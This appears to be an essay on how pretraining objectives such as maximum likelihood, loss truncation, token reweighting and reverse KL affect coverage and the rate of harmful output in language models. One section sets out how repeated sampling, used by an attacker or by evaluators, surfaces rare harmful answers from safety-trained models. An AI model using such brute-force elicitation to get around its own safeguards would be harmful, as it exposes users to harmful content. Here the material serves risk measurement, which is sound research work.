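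Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee good coverage later. As *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points out, best-of-$N$ always samples from the base model, while reinforcement learning samples from a model that keeps changing. Training on feedback can reduce diversity, and reinforcement learning can collapse a model's output onto a few modes even with a KL penalty. But coverage can also improve, and the effect can differ between models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on mathematics raised the number of competition problems solved at least once from 23 to 25 out of 30 for a Qwen model, but lowered it from 20 to 18 for a Gemma model.

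### Why maximum likelihood tends to cover its data

A low forward KL limits how much a model can miss. For $N \ge e$, Chen and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{KL(p\,\|\,q)}{\log(N/e)}$$

With a KL of 2 nats and $N = 1{,}000$, the bound is $2/5.9$, so the model misses at most about 34% of responses. A million attempts lower the bound only to 16%, and lowering it to 5% would take about $6\times10^{17}$ attempts.

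This formula uses the KL over the whole response, which makes the bound much weaker for long text. A gap of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 500 tokens, and the bound is then uninformative until $N$ reaches about 200 billion. Some pairs of distributions come close to the bound, so no formula based on KL alone could be much tighter. Yet base models often produce good long responses in far fewer attempts.

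KL is the average of $\log p/q$, which a few extreme cases can dominate, whereas $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ only counts the cases beyond a threshold. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a single rare response that has probability $r$ in the data, and a training set of $n$ examples. If $r$ is well above $1/n$, the response will appear in the training set, and its fitted probability will very likely be at least $r/2$. If $r$ is below about $1/n$, the response may never appear, in which case an unrestricted maximum likelihood fit gives it zero probability and the KL is infinite. But $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most about $1/n$, because the missing response makes up no more than that share of the data.

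They prove that something similar holds for any family of models that contains the data distribution. For $N \ge 8$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum likelihood model satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\log \mathcal{N}(c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ measures the richness of the family by the number of models needed for every member to be within $\alpha$ nats of one of them on every response. The left-hand term shrinks as $N$ grows. The right-hand term counts only large differences between models, on the order of $\log N$ nats. Neither term explicitly contains the response length, whereas the KL of a fitted model can grow in proportion to it. In this sense, coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

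The proof depends on the logarithm in the loss. Each training response that a model underweights by a factor of $N$ adds $\log N$ nats to its loss relative to the true distribution. A model that did this on many responses would fit the training set worse than the true distribution does. The maximum likelihood model fits the training set at least as well as every other model in its family, so if the family contains the true distribution, the maximum likelihood model must cover nearly all the data. Capping the penalty for improbable text would weaken this argument, because underweighting a response by a factor of a million would add no more to the loss than underweighting it by a factor of a thousand.

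For most of the paper, Chen and colleagues assume that the model family contains the data distribution. No finite network represents the distribution of web text exactly, and without this assumption their general bound can grow with the KL divergence between the data and the best available model. They also analyse the exact maximum likelihood solution, which gradient descent may not reach. For a simplified linear model, they show that stochastic gradient descent can have much worse coverage on long responses, and that normalising the gradients fixes this.

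Their experiments show how coverage can worsen during training when a model can't fit all its data. They trained a small GPT-2-style network to find paths through graphs with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Every graph had four valid paths, and the training data always showed one of them. In 90% of graphs, wherever there was a choice, the path went through odd nodes in odd layers and even nodes in even layers. In the other 10%, it did the opposite. Telling the two kinds of graph apart required a calculation over half the nodes, which was too hard for the network to learn. KL fell steadily during training, but coverage improved for a while and then deteriorated, as the network improved on the common graphs at the expense of the rare ones. For large $N$, the coverage profile predicted success in $N$ attempts better than KL did, and some other checkpoints performed better than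 the one with the lowest KL.

All of this training used maximum likelihood, so the objective encourages coverage of minority modes but does not ensure it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used graphs with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, and 5% of the graphs followed a rule the network could not learn. The final KL grew in proportion to the number of layers, while $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ stayed the same. The unlearnable graphs can add more to the KL as paths lengthen, but at most 0.05 to $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ at any length.

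### Repeated sampling finds harmful responses too

Nothing in these definitions depends on whether a response is good. If the reward function pays for harmful output, the best-of-$N$ theorem describes an attacker who asks the same question $N$ times and keeps the worst answer. The arithmetic for accidents is even simpler, because nobody has to select anything. If each sample is harmful with probability $h$, the chance of at least one harmful output in $N$ independent samples is $1-(1-h)^N$:

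| Harmful share of samples | 10 samples | 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | over 99.999% | over 99.999% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.999% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.999% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

If 1.4% of samples are harmful, the chance that 1,000 samples include no harmful ones is less than one in a million. Cutting the rate to 0.1% still leaves a 63% chance of at least one harmful sample.

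Good coverage of a corpus that contains harmful text also sets a minimum harm rate. Let $p(H)$ be the harmful share of the data. At least $p(H)-\mathrm{Cov}_N$ of the data is both harmful and covered, and the model gives each covered response more than $1/N$ of its probability in the data. So if $p(H)$ exceeds $\mathrm{Cov}_N$,

$$q(H) > \frac{p(H)-\mathrm{Cov}_N}{N}$$

In the corpus where 3% of documents are harmful, a model with a $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ of 1% must produce harmful output more than 0.2% of the time, which gives at least an 86% chance of one or more harmful outputs in 1,000 samples. If the model only achieves 1% at $N = 1{,}000$, the minimum falls to 0.002%, or about a 2% chance. This looser coverage thus allows a harm rate over a thousand times lower than the corpus's. Dropping every harmful document would add at most 0.03 to a model's $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. But without a harm label,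 an objective may instead lead the model to drop something like the worked parity answers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested repeated sampling on five small safety-trained models, using 313 harmful requests with no tricks in the wording. For each request, they compared a single answer, built from the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 random samples. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

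| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the error rate is lower. If errors fall evenly across requests, the rate is at most about 2 in 100,000 for that model's answers, though other models' answers may be harder to judge. The wide range also shows that models with similar results on a single answer can have very different tails. These models differ in pretraining and post-training, so the comparison does not show which stage caused the difference.

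Small tests easily miss rates this low. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* calculates that a model with no correct answers in 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 0.29%, the upper 95% confidence bound. If a harmful answer had that true rate, another 1,000 samples would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples that testing requires. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 8 million of giving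 a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but a 28% chance for the riskiest of 25 paraphrases.

Since the risk varies so much between prompts, a developer needs to know about the worst ones. With $n$ queries, the chance of at least one bad output is $1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on query $i$, and the few riskiest queries often dominate this chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk of the worst queries from a small test. They compute $p_i$ for each test query and convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p_i)$. Extreme value theory suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly with that score. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers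 of queries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less compute to estimate than the probability of useful instructions but is less relevant.

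Repeated sampling helps people most when they can recognise a success. A developer can check a mathematical answer automatically, and anyone can recognise abusive text. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon but can't tell a correct procedure from a wrong one gains much less from 1,000 different answers.

### Does a more precise model learn better?

If coverage is so useful for reinforcement learning, one might expect a flatter, more varied base model to be a better starting point. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, found the opposite. They treat next-token prediction as a one-step game. The model draws a token from its own distribution and receives a reward of $1/q$ if the token matches the text, where $q$ is the probability it gave to that token, and nothing otherwise. On average, this gives exactly the gradient of the log loss. They then change the reward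 for the correct token to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{(1-q)^{\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary maximum likelihood. A negative $\beta$ raises the reward for the correct token and concentrates probability on it, while a positive $\beta$ lowers that reward and leaves the distribution flatter. The reward for wrong tokens also varies by rank. One setting gives −0.1 to wrong tokens outside the model's 100 most likely, which suppresses the tail. Another gives +0.1 to wrong tokens within the top 100, which preserves plausible alternatives.

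Wu and colleagues trained three models. One has 4 billion parameters, one has 10 billion but uses only 0.5 billion for each token, and one has 20 billion but uses only 1 billion for each token. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens, midtrained it on 100 billion more with a larger share of reasoning text, and then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics with no KL penalty. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of individual answers that were correct, and the second is pass@64.

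| Pretraining setting | 4B | 10B | 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 20.5 / 51.0 | 14.4 / 47.5 | 34.8 / 65.6 |
| More precise ($\beta=-0.25$) | 21.3 / 50.4 | 16.2 / 50.8 | 36.1 / 67.5 |
| Flatter ($\beta=0.5$) | 21.4 / 50.1 | 14.5 / 49.6 | 32.4 / 68.0 |
| Tail suppressed | 21.3 / 51.2 | 16.5 / 49.9 | 36.0 / 67.6 |
| Alternatives rewarded | 21.2 / 50.3 | 14.7 / 49.4 | 34.1 / 64.6 |

Greater precision and tail suppression both improved the accuracy of the two larger models, by 1.2 to 2.1 points over maximum likelihood. The 4B model's accuracy varied by no more than a point across settings. The flatter 20B model had the lowest accuracy but the highest pass@64, as one would expect if it had kept a wider range of solutions. But its lead was only half a point, and the maximum likelihood model's pass@64 moved by more than two points between checkpoints. Wu and colleagues also report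 that the flatter setting lost its variety, with entropy collapsing early in reinforcement learning and answers becoming much shorter.

These results conflict less with the coverage principle than they seem to, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, while coverage measures whether enough of that probability reaches good responses. Probability placed on wrong tokens raises entropy but lowers coverage. The effect compounds over long answers. A model with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each token completes 1,000 tokens without one 37% of the time, but at 0.3% it does so only 5% of the time. Greater precision can therefore make a complete correct solution much more likely. The 20B base models fit this explanation, since before any reinforcement learning, pass@64 on mathematics was 66.8% for the more precise model, 63.1% for maximum likelihood and 64.8% for the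 flatter one. In the 10B models, though, the differences on mathematics were less than one percentage point.

The changes to the objective were also mild. Wu and colleagues' reward for the correct token is equivalent to multiplying the log loss at each token by

$$w = q^{\,1-(1-q)^{\beta}}$$

At $\beta = -0.25$ this weight never exceeds about 1.14, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it never falls below about 0.81. At both settings it approaches 1 as $q$ approaches zero, so the model still receives almost the full penalty for giving very little probability to text that occurs. The more precise setting sharpens the distribution while still training the model to cover modes, so its success is not evidence for an objective that lets the model drop whole modes.

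To settle this, someone would need to train such models several times each and measure pass@$K$ with thousands of samples, especially on problems whose solutions are rare in the corpus. If the more precise models still did best, greater precision would come with broader coverage. If the flatter models overtook them at large $K$, developers would have to trade off typical answers against rare ones. Wu and colleagues did not measure harmful output. Their objective does not use harm labels, so a more precise model would probably follow a toxic prompt at least as faithfully as a harmless one.

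## Loss truncation and other losses that discount surprising text

Maximum likelihood makes a model assign some probability to rare text because the penalty for assigning too little has no upper limit. When the rare text is wrong, the same penalty makes the model learn its mistakes. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) therefore proposed ignoring the training examples with the highest loss, and later methods similarly discount individual tokens. These methods discount text for being surprising, so they remove harm only to the extent that harmful text is more surprising than other text.

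### From total variation to a truncated loss

Kang and Hashimoto begin with a one-dimensional version of the bell-curve demonstration by Theis and colleagues. Most of the data lies around zero, and a smaller cluster of invalid points lies far to the right. Maximum likelihood places a single bell curve between the two. A curve of fixed width is centred on the average of the data, so with 80% of the points around 0 and 20% around 10, it would sit at 2, where there is hardly any data. The model's most likely output is then a bad one, so more cautious sampling can't fix the problem.

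A curve that minimises total variation distance stays on the main cluster. This distance is

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|$$

Total variation distance (TV) measures how easily someone could tell the model's text from the data. If a judge sees one text that is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible guess is right with probability $(1+TV)/2$, which is 50% at a distance of 0 and 100% at a distance of 1. The distance cannot exceed 1, and a few omissions increase it only slightly. A model that leaves out 3% of the data and is otherwise perfect has a total variation distance of 0.03, while its forward KL is infinite.

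Total variation doesn't distinguish harmless text from harmful text, though. Like forward KL, it is zero only when the model reproduces the data exactly, including the harmful text. The two measures lead to different errors when the model can't match the data.

Total variation is hard to minimise directly, because nobody knows $p(x)$ for real text. Pinsker's inequality offers an indirect route:

$$TV(p,q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(p\,\|\,q)$$

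A KL divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a distance of at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative. A 500-token document reaches 2 nats with a gap of only 0.004 nats per token.

Kang and Hashimoto improve the bound by removing part of the data. Let $p_t$ be the distribution that remains after removing any fraction $c$. Then

$$TV(p,q)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(p_t\,\|\,q) + 2c + c^2$$

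Removing a fraction $c$ of the data moves the distribution by at most $c$ in total variation, so $TV(p,q) \le TV(p_t,q) + c$. Squaring both sides, applying Pinsker's inequality to $TV(p_t,q)^2$ and using the fact that total variation never exceeds 1 proves the bound. For the model that omits 3% of the data, the bound on the distance is about 0.25. This is well above the true 0.03, but the original inequality gives no limit. Once $c$ exceeds 0.41, $2c + c^2$ exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative. Applying Pinsker's inequality without squaring first gives $TV(p,q) \le c + \sqrt{KL(p_t\,\|\,q)/2}$, which is tighter wherever either version is informative.

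The bound holds whichever data the developer removes, and searching through every possible subset is infeasible. Kang and Hashimoto remove the examples with the highest loss, as follows:

1. Train on all the data with the ordinary log loss. They call this a hot start.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and from these estimate the $1-c$ quantile, the value that a fraction $c$ of losses exceed. Update the estimate every 10,000 examples.
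3. Set the loss to zero for every example above that value, and train on the rest.

The hot start is necessary because an untrained model assigns low probability to all text. It also lets the model learn grammar and style from examples whose facts are wrong.

### Headlines with invented facts

Kang and Hashimoto tested the method on Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the text the model would see. One headline announced a Microsoft release on "Thursday", although the text named no day. The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of examples with a loss above 40 required invented facts. High loss was therefore a good sign, on this dataset, of the invented facts they wanted to remove.

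They set $c$ to 0.6, which discards most of the data and makes the truncated bound uninformative, since $2c + c^2$ is 1.56. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on the log loss for the same number of steps. HUSE estimates twice the error rate of the best judge, so a score of 1 means nobody could tell the headlines from human ones. Its quality and diversity components come from human ratings and model probabilities. Crowd workers separately rated, on a five-step scale, how much of each headline's information appeared in the article.

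| Training and sampling | HUSE | Quality | Diversity | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Truncation, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 | not rated |
| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 3.51 |
| Truncation, most probable tenth of samples | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 3.79 |
| Human headlines | – | – | – | 3.63 |

With ordinary sampling, truncation improved quality but reduced diversity, for a small net gain in HUSE. The model's headlines beat human ones on factual accuracy only when it also discarded nine-tenths of its samples, which removed most of its diversity. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable output, is the fairer comparison because its diversity is similarly low. Truncation still scored 0.28 points higher than beam search, with standard errors of about 0.05.

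High loss is a less reliable sign of invented facts in other datasets. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, fine-tuned a summarisation model on five datasets and counted outputs containing a name, number or date that was not in the source. Loss truncation lowered the share of such outputs from 69% to 43% on medical abstracts, but only from 77% to 73% on XSum, a set of one-line summaries of BBC articles. Before fine-tuning, examples with and without invented facts had almost the same average loss. After one pass through the data, their losses still overlapped heavily. In XSum, unsupported names and numbers had a lower average loss than supported ones.

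Flores and Cohan also tried checking every name and number in the training summaries against the source and deleting the sentences that failed. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, this reduced the rate of invented facts from 68% to 32%, while truncation reduced it only to 59%. Truncation did slightly better than the check on one small medical dataset. The check worked well on the news articles because it identified invented facts directly, much as a harm label identifies harmful text.

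### Discounting single tokens

Because an example's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, long examples tend to have high losses. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, found that loss truncation discarded long stories and produced a model whose stories were too short. Their own method, TaiLr, weights each token separately. They bound the distance between whole texts by a sum of distances at each token, and replace the unknown distribution of the next token with a mixture of the token that actually came next and the model's own prediction. The result is the log loss multiplied by

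$$w = \frac{q}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,q}$$

where $q$ is the model's probability for the correct token and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0$, every weight is 1 and the method is maximum likelihood. At $\gamma = 1$, the weight is $q$ itself, so the model learns least from the tokens it most underestimates. MixCE, a loss derived partly from reverse KL, has a similar weighting.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, TaiLr gives a token with a probability of 50% a weight of 0.91, and a token with a probability of 0.1% a weight of 0.01. It therefore removes nearly all of the penalty for very improbable tokens, which Wu and colleagues' "more precise" objective kept almost in full. The discount also changes which model is optimal. When only two tokens can follow a context, solving for the minimum at $\gamma = 0.1$ shows that the best model gives the rarer token no probability if it occurs less than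 about 9% of the time. In practice, Ji, Ke and colleagues keep all weights above a floor, which weakens this effect.

The best value of $\gamma$ was about 0.1 for translation but about 0.00001 for writing stories, where many continuations are reasonable. At the lower value, a token's weight halves only when its probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. Web text is closer to stories than to translation in this respect, so a well-tuned TaiLr might differ little from maximum likelihood in pretraining. The small change still helped with stories. On Mauve, a measure of how closely generated text as a whole resembles human text, TaiLr scored 64.6, compared with 56.4 for maximum likelihood and 45.4 for loss truncation.

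A low probability can mean that a token is wrong, or just that many tokens would have fitted. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, separate these cases by looking at the model's whole prediction. They compute

$$e = \big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}_{x_t}\big\|_2$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{x_t}$ is a vector with a 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for every other. Suppose the model gave that token a probability of 1%. If it spread the other 99% evenly over a thousand tokens, the error norm is 0.99. If it put all 99% on one other token, the norm is 1.40, close to the maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. The log loss is 4.6 nats in both cases. Error norm truncation discards only tokens with a high norm, where the model confidently expected something else.

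Li, Xu and colleagues tested this on English–French translation data after adding untranslated sentences equal to half the size of the original set. The maximum likelihood model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell from 36.5 to 28.6. With the same added noise, loss truncation scored 29.4, TaiLr 30.3 and error norm truncation 32.4. They also trained GPT-2 Large from scratch on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) on held-out articles was 25.9 with maximum likelihood, 24.6 with loss truncation and as low as 24.3 with error norm truncation. This is some evidence that truncation can work from scratch, but the model made five passes over a small and fairly clean corpus, so part of the gain may have come from less overfitting.

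### Fluent abuse is not surprising

Consider an invented corpus of 1,000 documents. Hateful posts in fluent, ordinary language have a low loss, technical documents and documents in minority languages have a high loss, and garbled text has the highest. Loss truncation with $c = 0.05$ removes the 50 documents with the highest loss:

| Kind of document | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 900 |
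| Fluent and hateful | 40 | 40 |
| Technical or minority-language | 40 | 10 |
| Garbled | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 |
| Hateful share | 4.0% | 4.2% |

Truncation removes all the garbled text and three-quarters of the technical and minority-language documents, which raises the hateful share. Removal by harm label would remove the hateful posts and keep the other documents if the labels were accurate. Truncating more wouldn't necessarily lower the hateful share. If $c$ were 0.6, as it was for the headlines, and the hateful posts were as predictable as ordinary documents, about 17 of them would remain among 400 documents, or 4.3%. If they were the most predictable documents, they would make up 10%.

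Truncation lowers the harmful share only if it removes more than a fraction $c$ of the harmful documents. Given the average losses that Welbl and colleagues measured, it might remove somewhat more than that fraction of toxic documents, but it would probably also remove a good deal of encyclopaedic text. It could remove some hazardous knowledge too, since a rare laboratory protocol is likely to have a high loss, but it would also remove harmless protocols.

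Weighting tokens can discount the start of abuse in a document much more than its continuation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.1% to the first abusive word in a polite discussion. At $\gamma = 0.1$, TaiLr gives that word a weight of 0.01. After a hateful prefix, however, hateful words are easy to predict. If each has a probability of 30%, its weight is 0.81, so the model still learns to continue the abuse. Such a loss might make unprompted abuse rarer while doing little to stop the model from continuing an abusive prompt. It would also discount the first word of an unexpected objection to the abuse. Error norm truncation would often keep even the first abusive word, because a discussion can continue in many ways and the model rarely gives a high probability to one particular word.

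### Strong and weak models

The same discount can help a model on one subject and harm it on another. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared losses for fine-tuning from the family

$$f_\alpha(q) = \frac{1-q^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this loss becomes the log loss. At $\alpha = 1$, it is $1-q$, which has the same gradient as TaiLr with $\gamma = 1$. The learning signal for the correct token is $q^\alpha(1-q)$. For a token with 1% probability, the signal is 0.99 under the log loss and about 0.01 under $1-q$.

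They fine-tuned several models on subjects the models knew well, partly or hardly at all. They measured prior knowledge by the average probability a model assigned to the training answers before fine-tuning. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The puzzles ask the model to read text drawn in large letters made of ordinary characters.

| Subject | Average probability beforehand | Score with log loss | Score with $1-q$ |
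|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 0.8 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Seven low-resource languages | not given | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Puzzles | 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Other models showed larger differences. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 22.7 on mathematics with the log loss, 36.5 with $1-q$, and 38.2 when training ignored tokens with a probability below 20%. But on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35% with the log loss and none with $1-q$. In Telugu, one of the low-resource languages, training Llama with $1-q$ lowered its score from 5.0 to 2.5, while the log loss raised it to 13.3. The low-resource languages correspond to the minority-language documents in the invented corpus, which are surprising because the model has not yet learned those languages.

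At the start of pretraining, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives them nearly equal probabilities, so the learning signal under $1-q$ is about 50,000 times weaker than under the log loss. Training from scratch therefore needs something like a hot start. Even later, the model will be good at common English prose while still learning Telugu, and one discount applied to the whole corpus would treat Telugu as noise. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest that such losses may be useful in late-stage pretraining, where the model is already competent but web text is still noisy. They did not test this directly, but they did add wrong labels to a multiple-choice dataset as a stand-in for noisy pretraining data. A 14-billion-parameter model then scored 27% with the log loss and 92% with $1-q$, compared with 95% and 93% on clean labels. It is hard to attribute the drop to the log loss alone, because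 a model that fits the labels well should still rank each correct answer first as long as that answer remains the most common label.

A pretraining experiment points the other way. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text and added target tokens chosen at random. When half of all targets were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats per token. They call this increase modest, though it doubles the perplexity. The ideal model for such data reserves half its probability for random tokens, which adds about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on clean text. This accounts for most of the 0.72 increase, so the model had learned the clean text almost as well as before and had learned the noise too. But the noisiest runs needed much larger batches to train stably.

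This weakens one argument for truncation in pretraining, which is that bad text prevents a large model from learning good text, but it doesn't weaken the argument that a model reproduces the bad text it learns.

### Reweighting by loss in pretraining

Recent work on pretraining often does the opposite of truncation. In *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and recalculated each sample's weight from its current loss. They compared three rules. The first raises the weight with the loss up to a cap, which keeps outliers from dominating. The second favours samples with a middling loss, and the third favours both extremes. Giving less weight to samples with a low loss generally worked best, since the model already predicts them well.

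Their theory supports this choice only if one setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every sample at once. This is a strong assumption, and it rules out the contradictory or invalid examples that motivated Kang and Hashimoto. Favouring high-loss samples would also not target harm. In the invented corpus, it would give more weight to technical documents and less to fluent hateful posts, but also less to ordinary prose.

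Some methods give less weight to whole topics or domains with high loss. *ToReMi* (2025), which used a model with 124 million parameters, adjusts topic weights in two stages and gives high-loss topics less weight late in training. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) weights each domain by roughly one over the square root of its average loss. In a run of 30 billion tokens with seven times as much general knowledge text as mathematics, this scored 12 points higher than equal weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.8 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A domain-level rule would not separate a hateful post from an ordinary one in the same forum. Rules for individual samples have a different problem, because a sample's loss mixes novelty, noise, the difficulty of the subject and the instability of short texts, as *DomainPilot* (2026) points out.

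These studies evaluate their methods mainly by training speed, perplexity and capability benchmarks. No published study appears to measure how truncation or loss-based reweighting in pretraining changes a model's harmful output. As a first test, researchers could compute an existing base model's loss on web pages labeled for harm, then measure what share of the harmful pages fall among the 5% of pages with the highest loss. If that share is 5% or less, removing the highest-loss pages would not reduce the harmful share of the corpus.

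## Reverse KL and adversarial training

Loss truncation discounts the parts of the training text that a model finds surprising. Reverse KL looks at the model's own output instead, and penalises text that the data would rarely or never contain:

$$KL(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

Reverse KL is appealing for safety because it lets a model leave out text with little penalty. If the model never samples a document, the average above has no term for that document, whereas the log loss would be infinite. A model trained this way could omit the worst text on the web, but it could just as easily omit other text instead.

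### Both directions have the same optimum

Reverse KL, like forward KL, is zero only when $q = p$. A model that can represent the data distribution, and that trains all the way to the optimum, will produce harmful documents at the same rate under both. Take again the corpus in which 3% of documents are harmful, and a model that gets everything right except how often it produces them:

| Harmful share of the model's output | Forward KL, nats per document | Reverse KL, nats per document |
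|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.073 | 0.026 |
| 0.01% | 0.142 | 0.030 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.030 |

The reverse KL penalty for producing too little harmful text is at most 0.030 nats. Reverse KL also pulls the model back towards a 3% harmful share less strongly than forward KL does. At a harmful share of 0.1%, scaling up the probability of all harmful documents lowers the forward KL with a slope of 0.029, but the reverse KL with a slope of only 0.0034. Training has to estimate that small slope from the model's own samples, only one in a thousand of which would be harmful. So a model that has lost some kind of text may take a long time to recover it, even though recovering it would lower the loss.

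*Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to a first approximation when a model is close to its target. The choice between them therefore matters only if the model cannot match the target or is still far from it. Any finite network trained on the web is in that position to some degree, so it matters which text the network fails to model.

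### Reverse KL keeps the most frequent mode

A short calculation by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoDMD*, a paper on speeding up video generators, gives the answer for a simple case. Suppose the data is a mixture of components that never produce the same text, with weights $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, and a model reproduces component $j$ perfectly and nothing else. On every text the model writes, $p(x) = \pi_j\,q(x)$, so

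$$KL(q\,\|\,p) = -\log \pi_j$$

If the components are the harmless 97% of the corpus and the harmful 3%, a model that keeps only the harmless part has a reverse KL of $-\log 0.97$, or 0.03 nats. A model that drops any other 3% has the same reverse KL, whether that 3% is the Telugu web pages, the chemistry papers or the posts in which people talk others out of suicide.

When a model imperfectly imitates the one component it keeps, its reverse KL is $-\log \pi_j$ plus the imitation error. For long documents, this error can easily matter more than the component's weight. With equal imitation error, keeping only the harmful 3% gives a reverse KL 3.5 nats higher than keeping only the other 97%, or just 0.007 nats per token over 500 tokens. If a model could keep only one of the two, and its imitation error were lower on formulaic abuse than on everything else by more than that margin, it would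 minimise reverse KL by writing only abuse.

Training with reverse KL instead of maximum likelihood would make a model produce hate less often after ordinary prompts but more reliably after hateful ones. Suppose people continue a hateful opening with more hate 80% of the time and with an objection 20% of the time. A maximum likelihood model that fits this context well matches those rates. A model that can represent only one kind of continuation has a reverse KL of 0.22 nats if it always continues with hate and 1.61 if it always objects, so minimizing reverse KL makes it continue with hate every time. After a neutral opening that people continue with hate 3% of the time, the same model would never produce hate. Real networks can represent many kinds of continuation at once, so they would shift only partly towards whichever is most common in context.

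### Why pretraining cannot compute reverse KL

The formula for reverse KL needs $p(x)$ for text that the model has just invented, but a corpus supplies only samples from $p$.

This obstacle affects far more than reverse KL. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* considers all $f$-divergences, a family that includes both KL divergences and total variation distance. Each has the form $\sum_x q(x)\,f(t)$, where $t = p(x)/q(x)$ and $f$ is a convex function. Differentiating this and rewriting the result as an average over the data gives the gradient

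$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\left(\frac{f(t)}{t} - f'(t)\right)\nabla\log q(x)\right]$$

A developer who has only samples cannot compute $t$, so the factor in brackets must be the same for every $t$. This holds only for multiples of $t\log t$, plus a term that does not affect training. These functions give forward KL, whose gradient weights every training text equally.

For reverse KL, the corresponding weight is $\frac{q}{p}\log\frac{q}{p}$, apart from a term that averages to zero. If the model underestimates a text's probability by a factor of 1,000, this weight has a magnitude of 0.007, compared with 1 under maximum likelihood, so reverse KL lets the model neglect rare text.

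The post's author and a collaborator minimised reverse KL by mistake in early experiments. Their models quickly collapsed onto a few modes. The models had a lower reverse KL but a higher forward KL, and their generations closely resembled one another. The author knows of few successes with reverse KL in pretraining.

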